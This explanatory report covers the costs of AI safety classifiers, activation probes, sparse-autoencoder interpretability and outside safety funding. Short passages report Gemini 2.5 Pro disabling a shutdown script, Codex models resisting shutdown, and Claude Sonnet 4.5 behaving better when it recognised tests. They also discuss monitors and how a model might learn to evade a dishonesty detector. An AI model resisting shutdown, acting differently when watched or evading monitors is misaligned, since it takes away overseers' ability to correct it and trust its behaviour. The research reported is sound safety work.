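| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

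Most of the fall from 150 to 27.8 came from a newer model and better engineering, which cut the compute needed to run the larger classifier to a third. Staging, which puts the small classifier in front of the larger one, accounted for the rest.

The staged-cost formula shows why the researchers then needed a cheaper first check to save much more. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share the paper reports. Halving the false alarms would have saved only about 12%.

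Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a probe, which takes the numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to give a score. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so with $c_1$ close to zero the formula gives a total of 0.055 units. This is lower than 0.43 by a factor of 7.8, and they report a reduction of about 8 times.

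The paper's headline 40-fold saving is relative to the most expensive system in the table, and the saving relative to the earlier design is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final overhead at about 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%, which was a percentage of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger model. But the table, which compares the systems with each other, shows a similar fall. For the imaginary lab with an 11% margin, a 1% overhead would reduce the margin by less than half a percentage point.

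The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 study, which used a small sample and different settings. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it.

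Data on protection are also limited, because serious failures were so rare. Testers would have found at most one failure in 198,000 independent attempts about 12% of the time if the final system were no better than the earlier design, and 48% of the time if it were only as good as the system with two classifiers. Anthropic cut the running cost by more than 96% with no sign of lost protection, which is enough to make adoption much easier, even though the results do not prove that the cheapest system is the safest.

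### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions about cost while building probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double running costs. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor. The probe they selected had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

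The weighting counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, to reflect what a company will tolerate when attacks are rare and nearly all customers are harmless. On some kinds of attack, the probe missed about twice as many as Flash did, so the probe alone would be less attractive to a developer who cared more about missed attacks.

The two worked better in combination, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. Sending 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. One combination beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These results come from prepared test sets, but they informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini.

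How much probes save depends on what they replace and how often the expensive monitor still has to run. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), adding probes to language-model monitors typically gave the same performance for a half to a third of the cost. That saving is useful but far less than fifty-fold, and a lab planning its budget would need to test the combination on its own traffic.

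### How running costs shape research

Several of these studies exist because an earlier safeguard used too much compute. Anthropic's first classifiers had an overhead of roughly 25%, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied how much of the model's own computation they could reuse. Their probes added almost no computation and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. They also retrained only the last layer of a copy of the model, which slightly outperformed a separate classifier with an overhead of about 25%. For commercial reasons they published illustrative costs instead of real ones, so outsiders cannot check exactly how much Anthropic would save.

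Training costs also narrow the choice of methods. Google's probes had to work on very long inputs, but training them on such inputs made training 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues wanted a method they could afford to retrain often, so they looked for designs that could learn from short texts and still work on long ones. The best of these had an error of 2.50%, compared with 2.38% for a probe trained on long inputs.

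Monitoring overhead leaves out some of the costs of monitoring. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more inference compute to do the same job. A lab that chose it for easier monitoring would spend more on safety, but its monitoring overhead could look lower, because the extra compute would count as part of the work being monitored.

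Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 20% are therefore a poor guide to which company monitors more efficiently. Anthropic's classifiers screen for one family of dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), mostly in conversations. OpenAI's investigators go through long records of agents using tools and look for data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get past safeguards. If Anthropic needed a separate compute-intensive check for each new danger, its overhead would grow with the number of dangers, although the probes themselves would add almost nothing.

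If checks need less compute, labs may monitor more workloads rather than use less compute on monitoring. The compute needed for a 20% overhead on one workload would cover a 1% overhead on twenty workloads of the same size. This would improve safety, but it would not give researchers any more compute for experiments.

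## What interpretability research costs and who funds it

The probes that Anthropic and Google use as safeguards are cheap partly because researchers decide in advance what each one should detect. Much interpretability research has the harder aim of finding out what a model represents when nobody knows what to look for. Sparse autoencoders became the main tool for this, but researchers disagree about whether they are worth the cost.

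### Where the cost arises

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record its internal activity at one place in the network, called a site. Each token produces a list $x$ of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one and then back again. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

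The list $f$ has $M$ numbers, one for each feature, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. The second step rebuilds the original activity from the few features that remain. Training adjusts the two grids of weights, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the offsets $b$ to make this total as small as possible:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times \text{number of active features}$$

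A high $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features but makes the copy less accurate. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so researchers usually train several autoencoders at each site.

Each grid has $n \times M$ weights, and using a weight takes two operations, so the two steps take $4nM$ operations per token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, which makes $12nM$ in total. With activity 4,096 numbers wide, 131,072 features and 8 billion tokens, training takes

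$$12 \times 4{,}096 \times 131{,}072 \times 8 \times 10^9 \approx 5 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

That is about 58 chip-hours, or about $120, on a chip like the H100 at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. An autoencoder of the same width would take about a day to train on eight of Google's older chips, based on figures from Lieberum and colleagues.

Running the model to produce the activity costs more than training the autoencoder. A model with 9 billion parameters needs about 18 billion operations per token, so 8 billion tokens take 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations and cost about $320. Storing the activity from one site at two bytes per number takes 66 terabytes. Renting that storage at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month adds about $1,300 a month.

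These costs rise quickly when autoencoders are trained throughout a model. A model with 42 layers and three sites in each has 126 sites. Training one autoencoder per site takes 6.5 × 10²¹ operations in total and costs about $15,000, while training five per site costs about $73,000. The model's stored activity takes up 8.3 petabytes regardless of how many autoencoders use it, and renting that much storage would cost $165,000 a month.

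Researchers then have to work out what the features mean. An AI model usually labels each feature after reading passages in which it was active. If the model reads 2,000 tokens per feature at $1 per million tokens, labelling 131,072 features costs about $260. Testing the labels is harder. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly, because the test gave little weight to false positives. To find false positives, a capable model has to predict the feature's activity across a lot of other text. Gao and colleagues considered this extremely expensive with GPT-4 and used a cheaper method based on pattern matching.

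### What real projects used

Gemma Scope is a free collection of more than 2,000 autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. Google DeepMind announced a larger collection for the Gemma 3 family in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder on one layer of GPT-4. Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, describes in *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* how it collected activity from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters.

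The last column of the table is an estimate at $2 per chip-hour, not what anyone paid.

| Project | Model | Reported scale | Estimated chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 23 petabytes stored | $140,000 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, one layer | 16 million features; 40 billion tokens | $75,000 to $300,000, without the cost of running GPT-4 |
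| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters | Over 1 trillion parameters trained; about 110 petabytes stored | $110,000, without the cost of running Gemma |
| Goodfire, 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking, one layer | 3 billion tokens; about 33 terabytes after compression | $1,000, for collecting the activity only |

The first estimate uses about 3.1 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3's training. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations, so the range covers widths from 4,096 to 16,384. The figure for Gemma Scope 2 assumes that each autoencoder was trained on 8 billion tokens, as much of the first Gemma Scope collection was. Goodfire used ten machines with eight chips each for six hours.

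These sums are small for a frontier lab. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $75,000 a minute. Researchers' time costs much more than the chips. Ten people wrote the *Gemma Scope* paper. If each spent half a year on it and cost Google $500,000 a year (both invented figures), their time cost $2.5 million, 18 times the estimated cost of the chips. Goodfire's collection run was cheap only because its engineers had modified the software that runs the model. A simpler approach on the same machines would have taken nearly a week.

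Storage is the bigger obstacle for a university group. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activity on disk for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating it, but Google owns its disks. A group renting storage at the assumed price would pay four times as much to store one site's activity for a month as to rerun a 9-billion-parameter model. Outside researchers would often do better to generate the activity while they train, but they must then choose their settings in advance.

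### Why fuller coverage costs so much more

The OpenAI autoencoder had 16 million features and still missed a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activity in GPT-4 with the autoencoder's copy, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. (OpenAI's Superalignment team did this work. The paper appeared in June 2024, a month after the company disbanded the team.)

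Larger autoencoders capture more, but the compute needed to train them rises faster than their size. For autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly with the number of features to the power of 0.65. Compute depends on features multiplied by tokens, so it grew with the number of features to the power of 1.65, and ten times as many features required about 45 times as much compute.

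In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Going from 16 million features to a billion would multiply the cost by roughly 900, raising the OpenAI estimate to between $70 million and $270 million for a single layer. This extrapolates far beyond anything Gao and colleagues trained, and better methods could greatly reduce the cost. Still, it explains how students can afford interpretability projects even though a complete analysis is too expensive for a lab.

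Labs also pay to train some features that turn out to be useless. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Gao and colleagues, Anthropic's largest autoencoder for that model had 34 million features, but only 12 million were ever active in normal use, so 12 million is a better measure of what the researchers had found. Gao and colleagues reduced the inactive share to 7% by changing how training starts and adding a term that revives unused features.

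Following a calculation through the whole model takes even more computing. In 2025 Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaced parts of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's calculations using interpretable features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. An 18-layer model needs 18 grids of weights for reading and 171 for writing, about five times as many as with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a 60-layer model, the cross-layer version would need about 16 times as many as separate transcoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 sizes, and warns that the computing needed to trace circuits can grow very large for bigger models.

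### Why labs pay for it

Labs fund interpretability partly to check models before release. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted the pattern and reran the tests, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8%.

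This example is the strongest argument in these sources for funding interpretability, because without interpretability work Anthropic would have had a misleading result just before a release. It isn't conclusive, since the subtracted pattern might have included something that kept the model well behaved, though Google DeepMind's team thought this unlikely. The example also doesn't support using sparse autoencoders, which did no better here than the simpler method of subtracting a pattern.

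Amodei argued for more investment in interpretability because, by his estimates, it would probably not be ready in time. He expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, and urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field.

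The argument also depends on extra money speeding up the research. That would happen if the main obstacle were the size of autoencoders, but not if autoencoders are the wrong tool. Anthropic's progress towards its goal is hard to judge, though the company warned in its 2026 prospectus that it might become less able to measure its models' alignment.

Amodei also had a commercial reason. Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require a lender to explain a refusal. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. If interpretability becomes a selling point, labs will have a reason both to fund it and to keep the best methods secret. So far Anthropic has published its circuit-tracing tools, and some of them run on transcoders that Google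 DeepMind trained.

OpenAI took a cheaper approach, which was to read the reasoning its models write out. According to the website Frontier Voices, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that the company's main interpretability strategy was to keep this reasoning faithful to what the model actually believes. OpenAI leaves parts of the reasoning out of training so that the model isn't rewarded for making them look good. Because the model already writes the reasoning, the approach needs no autoencoder or petabytes of storage. Pachocki called it "somewhat fragile", because training on the reasoning, even indirectly through users' reactions to it, could make it less faithful. By 2026 OpenAI's monitoring also used detectors on models' internal activity.

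### Google DeepMind's decision to cut back

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had worked on the first Gemma Scope, announced that their team at Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They had tested autoencoders on a task where they thought autoencoders might outperform other methods. The task was to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, even when the user tried to disguise it in new ways.

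The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) that had not appeared in training. They also included harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as a request to repeat the text in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe can rely on accidental patterns in its training data. The researchers expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to avoid this and work better on unfamiliar prompts.

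The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and one that used about 20 features fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity also did worse than one trained on the original, so the copy had lost some of the information the task needed.

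In the worked example, a probe has 4,096 weights and an autoencoder has more than a billion. The comparison slightly favoured the probe in one respect, because the researchers had used autoencoders to find accidental formatting differences in the data that might have misled the probe, and had then removed them. The researchers thought they could have found these differences without autoencoders, given more time.

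Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups were getting similar ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders even at spotting poor data. The same group wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong simpler method. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known true features, and autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Autoencoders may do better or worse on real models, but nobody can run the same check there because nobody knows those models' true features.

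These results are good evidence that a lab should not train an autoencoder to detect something it can already describe. They are weaker evidence against using autoencoders to find unexpected problems, because a probe needs labelled examples and so cannot detect a problem that nobody has thought of. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team accepts this, calling autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery and crediting them with helping to extract a hidden goal from a model, but judges that they did not justify the field's level of investment.

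*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to how the team now measures progress. Interpretability is expensive, and if researchers always compare it with cheap methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that beats those methods will continue, whether or not it produced any understanding. This is a danger for tasks like detecting harmful requests, but less of one when the test itself requires understanding. In one such test, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A funder who wants understanding can pay for more tests like this and still measure progress.

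The cutback was mainly about researchers' time. Google DeepMind still released the much larger Gemma Scope 2 for other people to use in December 2025, about nine months later. The team also denies that it changed direction to prove its usefulness to Google, and says it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. That is the team's own account, but the weak results are enough to explain the change of direction.

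The team now tries the cheapest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. They made clear in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, and Gemini complied every time. The researchers didn't need methods that use the model's internals, which would have been expensive on a model that size.

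### What Goodfire sells

Investors have continued to fund interpretability. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, according to Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*, and $50 million in April 2025, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*. Anthropic invested in the second round. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million, more than a thousand times the estimated chip bill for the first Gemma Scope.

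Goodfire helps customers build and run models and make scientific discoveries. Its work on building and running models includes finding faults, changing behaviour and monitoring models in use. In one project it used interpretability during training to halve a language model's hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). Goodfire staff told the podcast Latent Space about probes that add almost no delay and filters that check each token for safety problems. In its scientific work, Goodfire studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of possible markers for Alzheimer's disease. It also works with the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, which has a model trained on DNA.

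Some of this is useful for safety. The methods companies pay for to reduce hallucinations could also reduce other bad behaviour, and Goodfire's work on Kimi K2 Thinking made it possible to study and steer a very large model. But a hospital has little reason to pay for a search for hidden goals in a future version of Claude. The natural buyers are a few frontier labs, most of which have their own interpretability teams. The $207 million from investors reflects expected rather than actual sales, and Goodfire's February announcement names partners but gives no sales figures.

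Goodfire's use of interpretability in training has also caused a dispute among safety researchers over whether it weakens interpretability as an independent check, according to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*. Suppose a lab has a detector for dishonesty and rewards a model whenever the detector finds none. The model might become honest or learn to be dishonest in a way the detector misses, and the lab could no longer use the detector to tell which had happened. Reserving some detectors for testing would reduce this risk, but it means paying for two sets, and a customer who wants fewer hallucinations soon has little reason to pay for the second.

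Goodfire also does basic research, some of which could make autoencoders less necessary. In October 2026 its researcher Nick Cammarata reported on GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons, the individual units whose activity an autoencoder tries to untangle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata had interpreted 1.7% of them in 2023. With modern AI tools, he now finds that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. If researchers can read neurons directly, they can spend money on AI labelling instead of training autoencoders.

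Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such readings can ever guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless could behave differently in combination with others. It is also unclear whether the method works on the millions of neurons in a frontier model. If it does, interpretability costs will depend much more on the price of running AI models than on the price of training or storage.

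### What researchers can do without a lab's own model

Amodei thinks much of interpretability suits universities, because it resembles basic science and much of it needs little compute. Free tools such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders make this easier. Google DeepMind reports that researchers used the first version to study hallucination, uncover secret knowledge in a model and train safer models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2 to study how training on example answers changes a model. These researchers didn't have to pay to train the autoencoders again, and anyone can repeat their work.

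Researchers can use open models to invent methods, compare them with simpler methods and study how training changes a model. These models can be large. Collecting activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking would take about $1,000 of rented chips, or time on a shared computing facility, but a researcher would still need engineers as good as Goodfire's. Very small models are cheaper but less informative. Google DeepMind's team warns that researchers who study a model like GPT-2 Small can end up explaining quirks that don't occur in frontier models.

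Other studies need access to the lab's own model. Only Anthropic could examine Sonnet 4.5's internal activity before release, and outsiders rarely have a frontier model's training data, which they would need to trace where a behaviour came from. Neither a bigger grant nor a job at a rival lab provides this access. After Google DeepMind's team had explained Gemini's resistance to being shut down, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Google DeepMind's researchers suspected that training on coding puzzles caused this, but they could not check because the models were closed.

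## Money and computing power for researchers outside the labs

Researchers outside the labs usually cannot buy access to a closed model's parameters, but funding still pays for their salaries, rented chips and experiments on open models. This funding was scarce for years. The largest funder of this work committed $168 million to it in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Anthropic now spends more than that on compute and infrastructure in two days. Outside funding has since grown several times, and most of the growth depends on fortunes made in technology.

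### Who funds outside research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (including training new researchers) in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

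These totals leave out biosecurity, which Coefficient Giving counts separately. They also count money promised rather than money paid out. Coefficient Giving's $68 million grant to Epoch AI covers three years, so if the whole sum counts towards 2026, the total overstates what researchers can spend this year. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all causes, including global health and animal welfare. AI safety was therefore about a third of its giving.

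The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, gives figures for ten other funders, though many of the figures are best guesses from public information. The table shows the largest, with Coefficient Giving's own totals for comparison.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | What the total counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
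| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Mostly other donors' money that it directs |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | AI resilience, which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Work on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly work on extinction risks from AI |
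| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Safety research, mainly at universities |

The bulletin's figures for all eleven funders add up to roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to each other. The 2026 total is also uncertain, because the estimate for Longview just doubles its growth in the first half of the year, and much of the OpenAI Foundation's money will go to work that is not AI safety research in the usual sense. Even so, outside funding has probably at least doubled in a year, since Coefficient Giving's increase alone would be enough to double it.

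Coefficient Giving is using the money to make much larger grants. Its largest AI safety grant was $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment theory and experiments. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs. Resolution plans to use AI models for much of the reasoning and to run small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be misaligned, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.

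Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, funds research on a more traditional scale. In 2025 it gave $10 million to 27 projects, an average of $370,000 each. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, in 2026 the foundation offered $300,000 to $1 million for research on detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models, but its wider AI programme focuses more on beneficial uses and on speeding up capabilities.

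Small grants still matter for people with no track record. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes a platform that gives individual researchers and engineers a budget to pass on to projects they choose. In 2023, these regrantors gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. They also gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who used it to release software for sparse autoencoders and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. These examples show that six months of salary can be enough to start a career in the field, but Manifund picked them for a fundraising appeal, so they are weak evidence about the average grant.

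Governments give less through grants of this kind. The US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023 through a programme on safe learning systems that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The European Commission has focused on evaluation. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Canada runs a research programme through its AI safety institute and contributes to a British fund that is the largest government-led fund for alignment.

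### The UK's Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in the summer of 2025 with a coalition of governments, companies and charities. On 20 February 2026 it announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the money available at over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia also contributed.

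Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000. At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, £27 million is about $36 million. Resolution alone is due to receive more than four times that amount.

Canada's programme at the research organisation CIFAR funds the coalition's Canadian projects, and four Canadian researchers received grants in the first round, according to Amii (2026), the Alberta institute where two of them work. This arrangement lets a government support an international programme while spending its money at home. The £27 million is therefore a sum of separate contributions with different rules, and the coalition has not published the size of each.

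The research covers fields such as economics, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity, as well as machine learning. This choice suits a fund of this size, because a mathematician studying whether one AI system can reliably check another may need a few good colleagues and no chips. The results could apply to models that do not exist yet, but theory is slow and may not apply to the models that companies build.

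The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and API credits, which pay for queries to a company's models, to projects that do need computing power. The institute describes this as enough for experiments "beyond typical academic reach" but does not publish the amounts. If a project spent a fifth of an average grant, or about $120,000, on renting chips at $2 per chip-hour, it could run about seven chips for a year (60,000 chip-hours). That would pay for many interpretability experiments on open models, but for only about 5% of the training run of 10²⁴ operations in the earlier example.

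Grant holders can also consult the institute's alignment researchers, which may help newcomers to the field more than the credits do. The institute has hired over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and has priority access to leading models.

In February the government promised that a second round would open in the summer. By August the institute had closed applications and said on the project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. A university group usually needs several years of funding to hire a doctoral student or keep an experienced engineer, and the first-round winners cannot count on a renewal.

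### Compute as a gift

In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers $250 million of computing over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider research community, and some to Imperial College London and to two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* described the gift as one of Britain's efforts to lead in evaluating AI despite having no major AI developer.

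At $2 per chip-hour, $50 million pays for 25 million chip-hours a year, enough to keep about 2,850 chips running constantly. That could give 400 research groups seven chips each, a very large increase for academic safety research.

Nvidia's pledge is tiny beside what a lab spends on computing power. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX's AI business will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). That is about $102 million a day, so a year of Nvidia's pledge equals about half a day of one of Anthropic's contracts.

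The value of the pledge also depends on the price Nvidia puts on a chip-hour. At $4, researchers would get half as many hours from the $50 million as at $2. Nvidia will pay its British cloud partners to provide the computing, so the pledge also supports customers for its chips. It has not yet agreed on the suppliers, technical design or commercial terms. Some of the research will use Nvidia's own software for running agents securely. These arrangements don't make the computing less useful for finding flaws in AI agents, but a cash grant of the same size would let researchers choose their own tools or hire people.

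Researchers outside the labs may find it harder to get engineers than computing power. Computing credits cannot pay the engineer who gets an experiment to run on a hundred chips at once, so a university that receives a large allocation of credits without money for engineers could leave part of it unused.

### What academics can run

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024), the best-known survey of academics' computing power, is small, covering 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing at 3 or less out of 5, and only about a tenth had access to Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip at leading labs. Dissatisfied researchers may have been more likely to respond, and universities have bought newer machines since. But the gap was so large that neither problem changes the overall conclusion that academics have much less computing power than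 the labs.

A shortage of computing power limits the number of training runs a researcher can do, as well as the size of the model. Khandelwal and colleagues showed that a language model with a billion parameters, originally trained on 64 chips in 3 days, could be trained on 4 chips in 18 days. That helps a researcher who needs one such model, but a fair test of whether a change in the training data makes models more deceptive might need ten runs, five with the change and five without. At these speeds, the ten runs would take a month on 64 chips and six months on 4 chips.

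Four H100s running all year provide about 35,000 chip-hours. The larger training run mentioned above, at 10²⁴ operations, needs 1.1 million, so it would take them 32 years. Academics with this much equipment have good reasons to study finished models, train very small ones, or work on theory.

An earlier survey seems to be evidence against this. *"The Main Resource is the Human"*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers. More of them named skilled people than computing power as what limited their choice of projects and as what they would spend extra money on.

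Both surveys can be right, because researchers who have already chosen questions they can study with four chips will not feel short of chips and will notice a lack of colleagues first. To find out how a shortage of chips affects what researchers choose to study, a survey would have to ask what they would study if computing were free. The 2023 survey also covered AI research in general. Safety researchers who want to know how frontier models behave are less free to use a smaller model, because the behaviour they care about may not appear in it.

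Shared facilities solve part of the problem. The US National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models on shared machines. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to the service. The service can read or change a model's internal activity while the model runs, which companies' APIs rarely allow, and then return the results.

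Research groups can save chips by sharing one copy of a model in memory. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If ten university groups each loaded their own copy, they would need 110 chips, and each group's chips would sit idle between its experiments. With one shared copy they need eleven, though they may sometimes have to wait. This works well for interpretability, where most experiments run a model briefly, but less well for research that changes the model's parameters, because each group needs its own version.

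Public research clouds offer more general help. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives US researchers time on government machines and services donated by companies. In Britain, the University of Bristol runs the Isambard-AI supercomputer, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Even a national machine is small compared with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, and safety projects must compete for time on it with medicine, climate science and every other field. None of these shared facilities can give researchers access to a closed frontier model.

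### Money that depends on share prices

In November 2022, AI safety research lost one of its biggest philanthropic backers when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, went bankrupt. The exchange's Future Fund had planned to give away at least $100 million that year. The fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and some people who had already received money worried that the bankruptcy court would make them return it. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud.

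The head of an animal charity quoted in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* said that grantees of the same group of donors have since learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. AI safety has made limited progress on this. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the bulletin's total for 2026, and it is Resolution's only funder so far, although Resolution hopes to find others. The nonprofit lab FAR.AI has spread its risk better, with over $30 million in commitments in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient Giving (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

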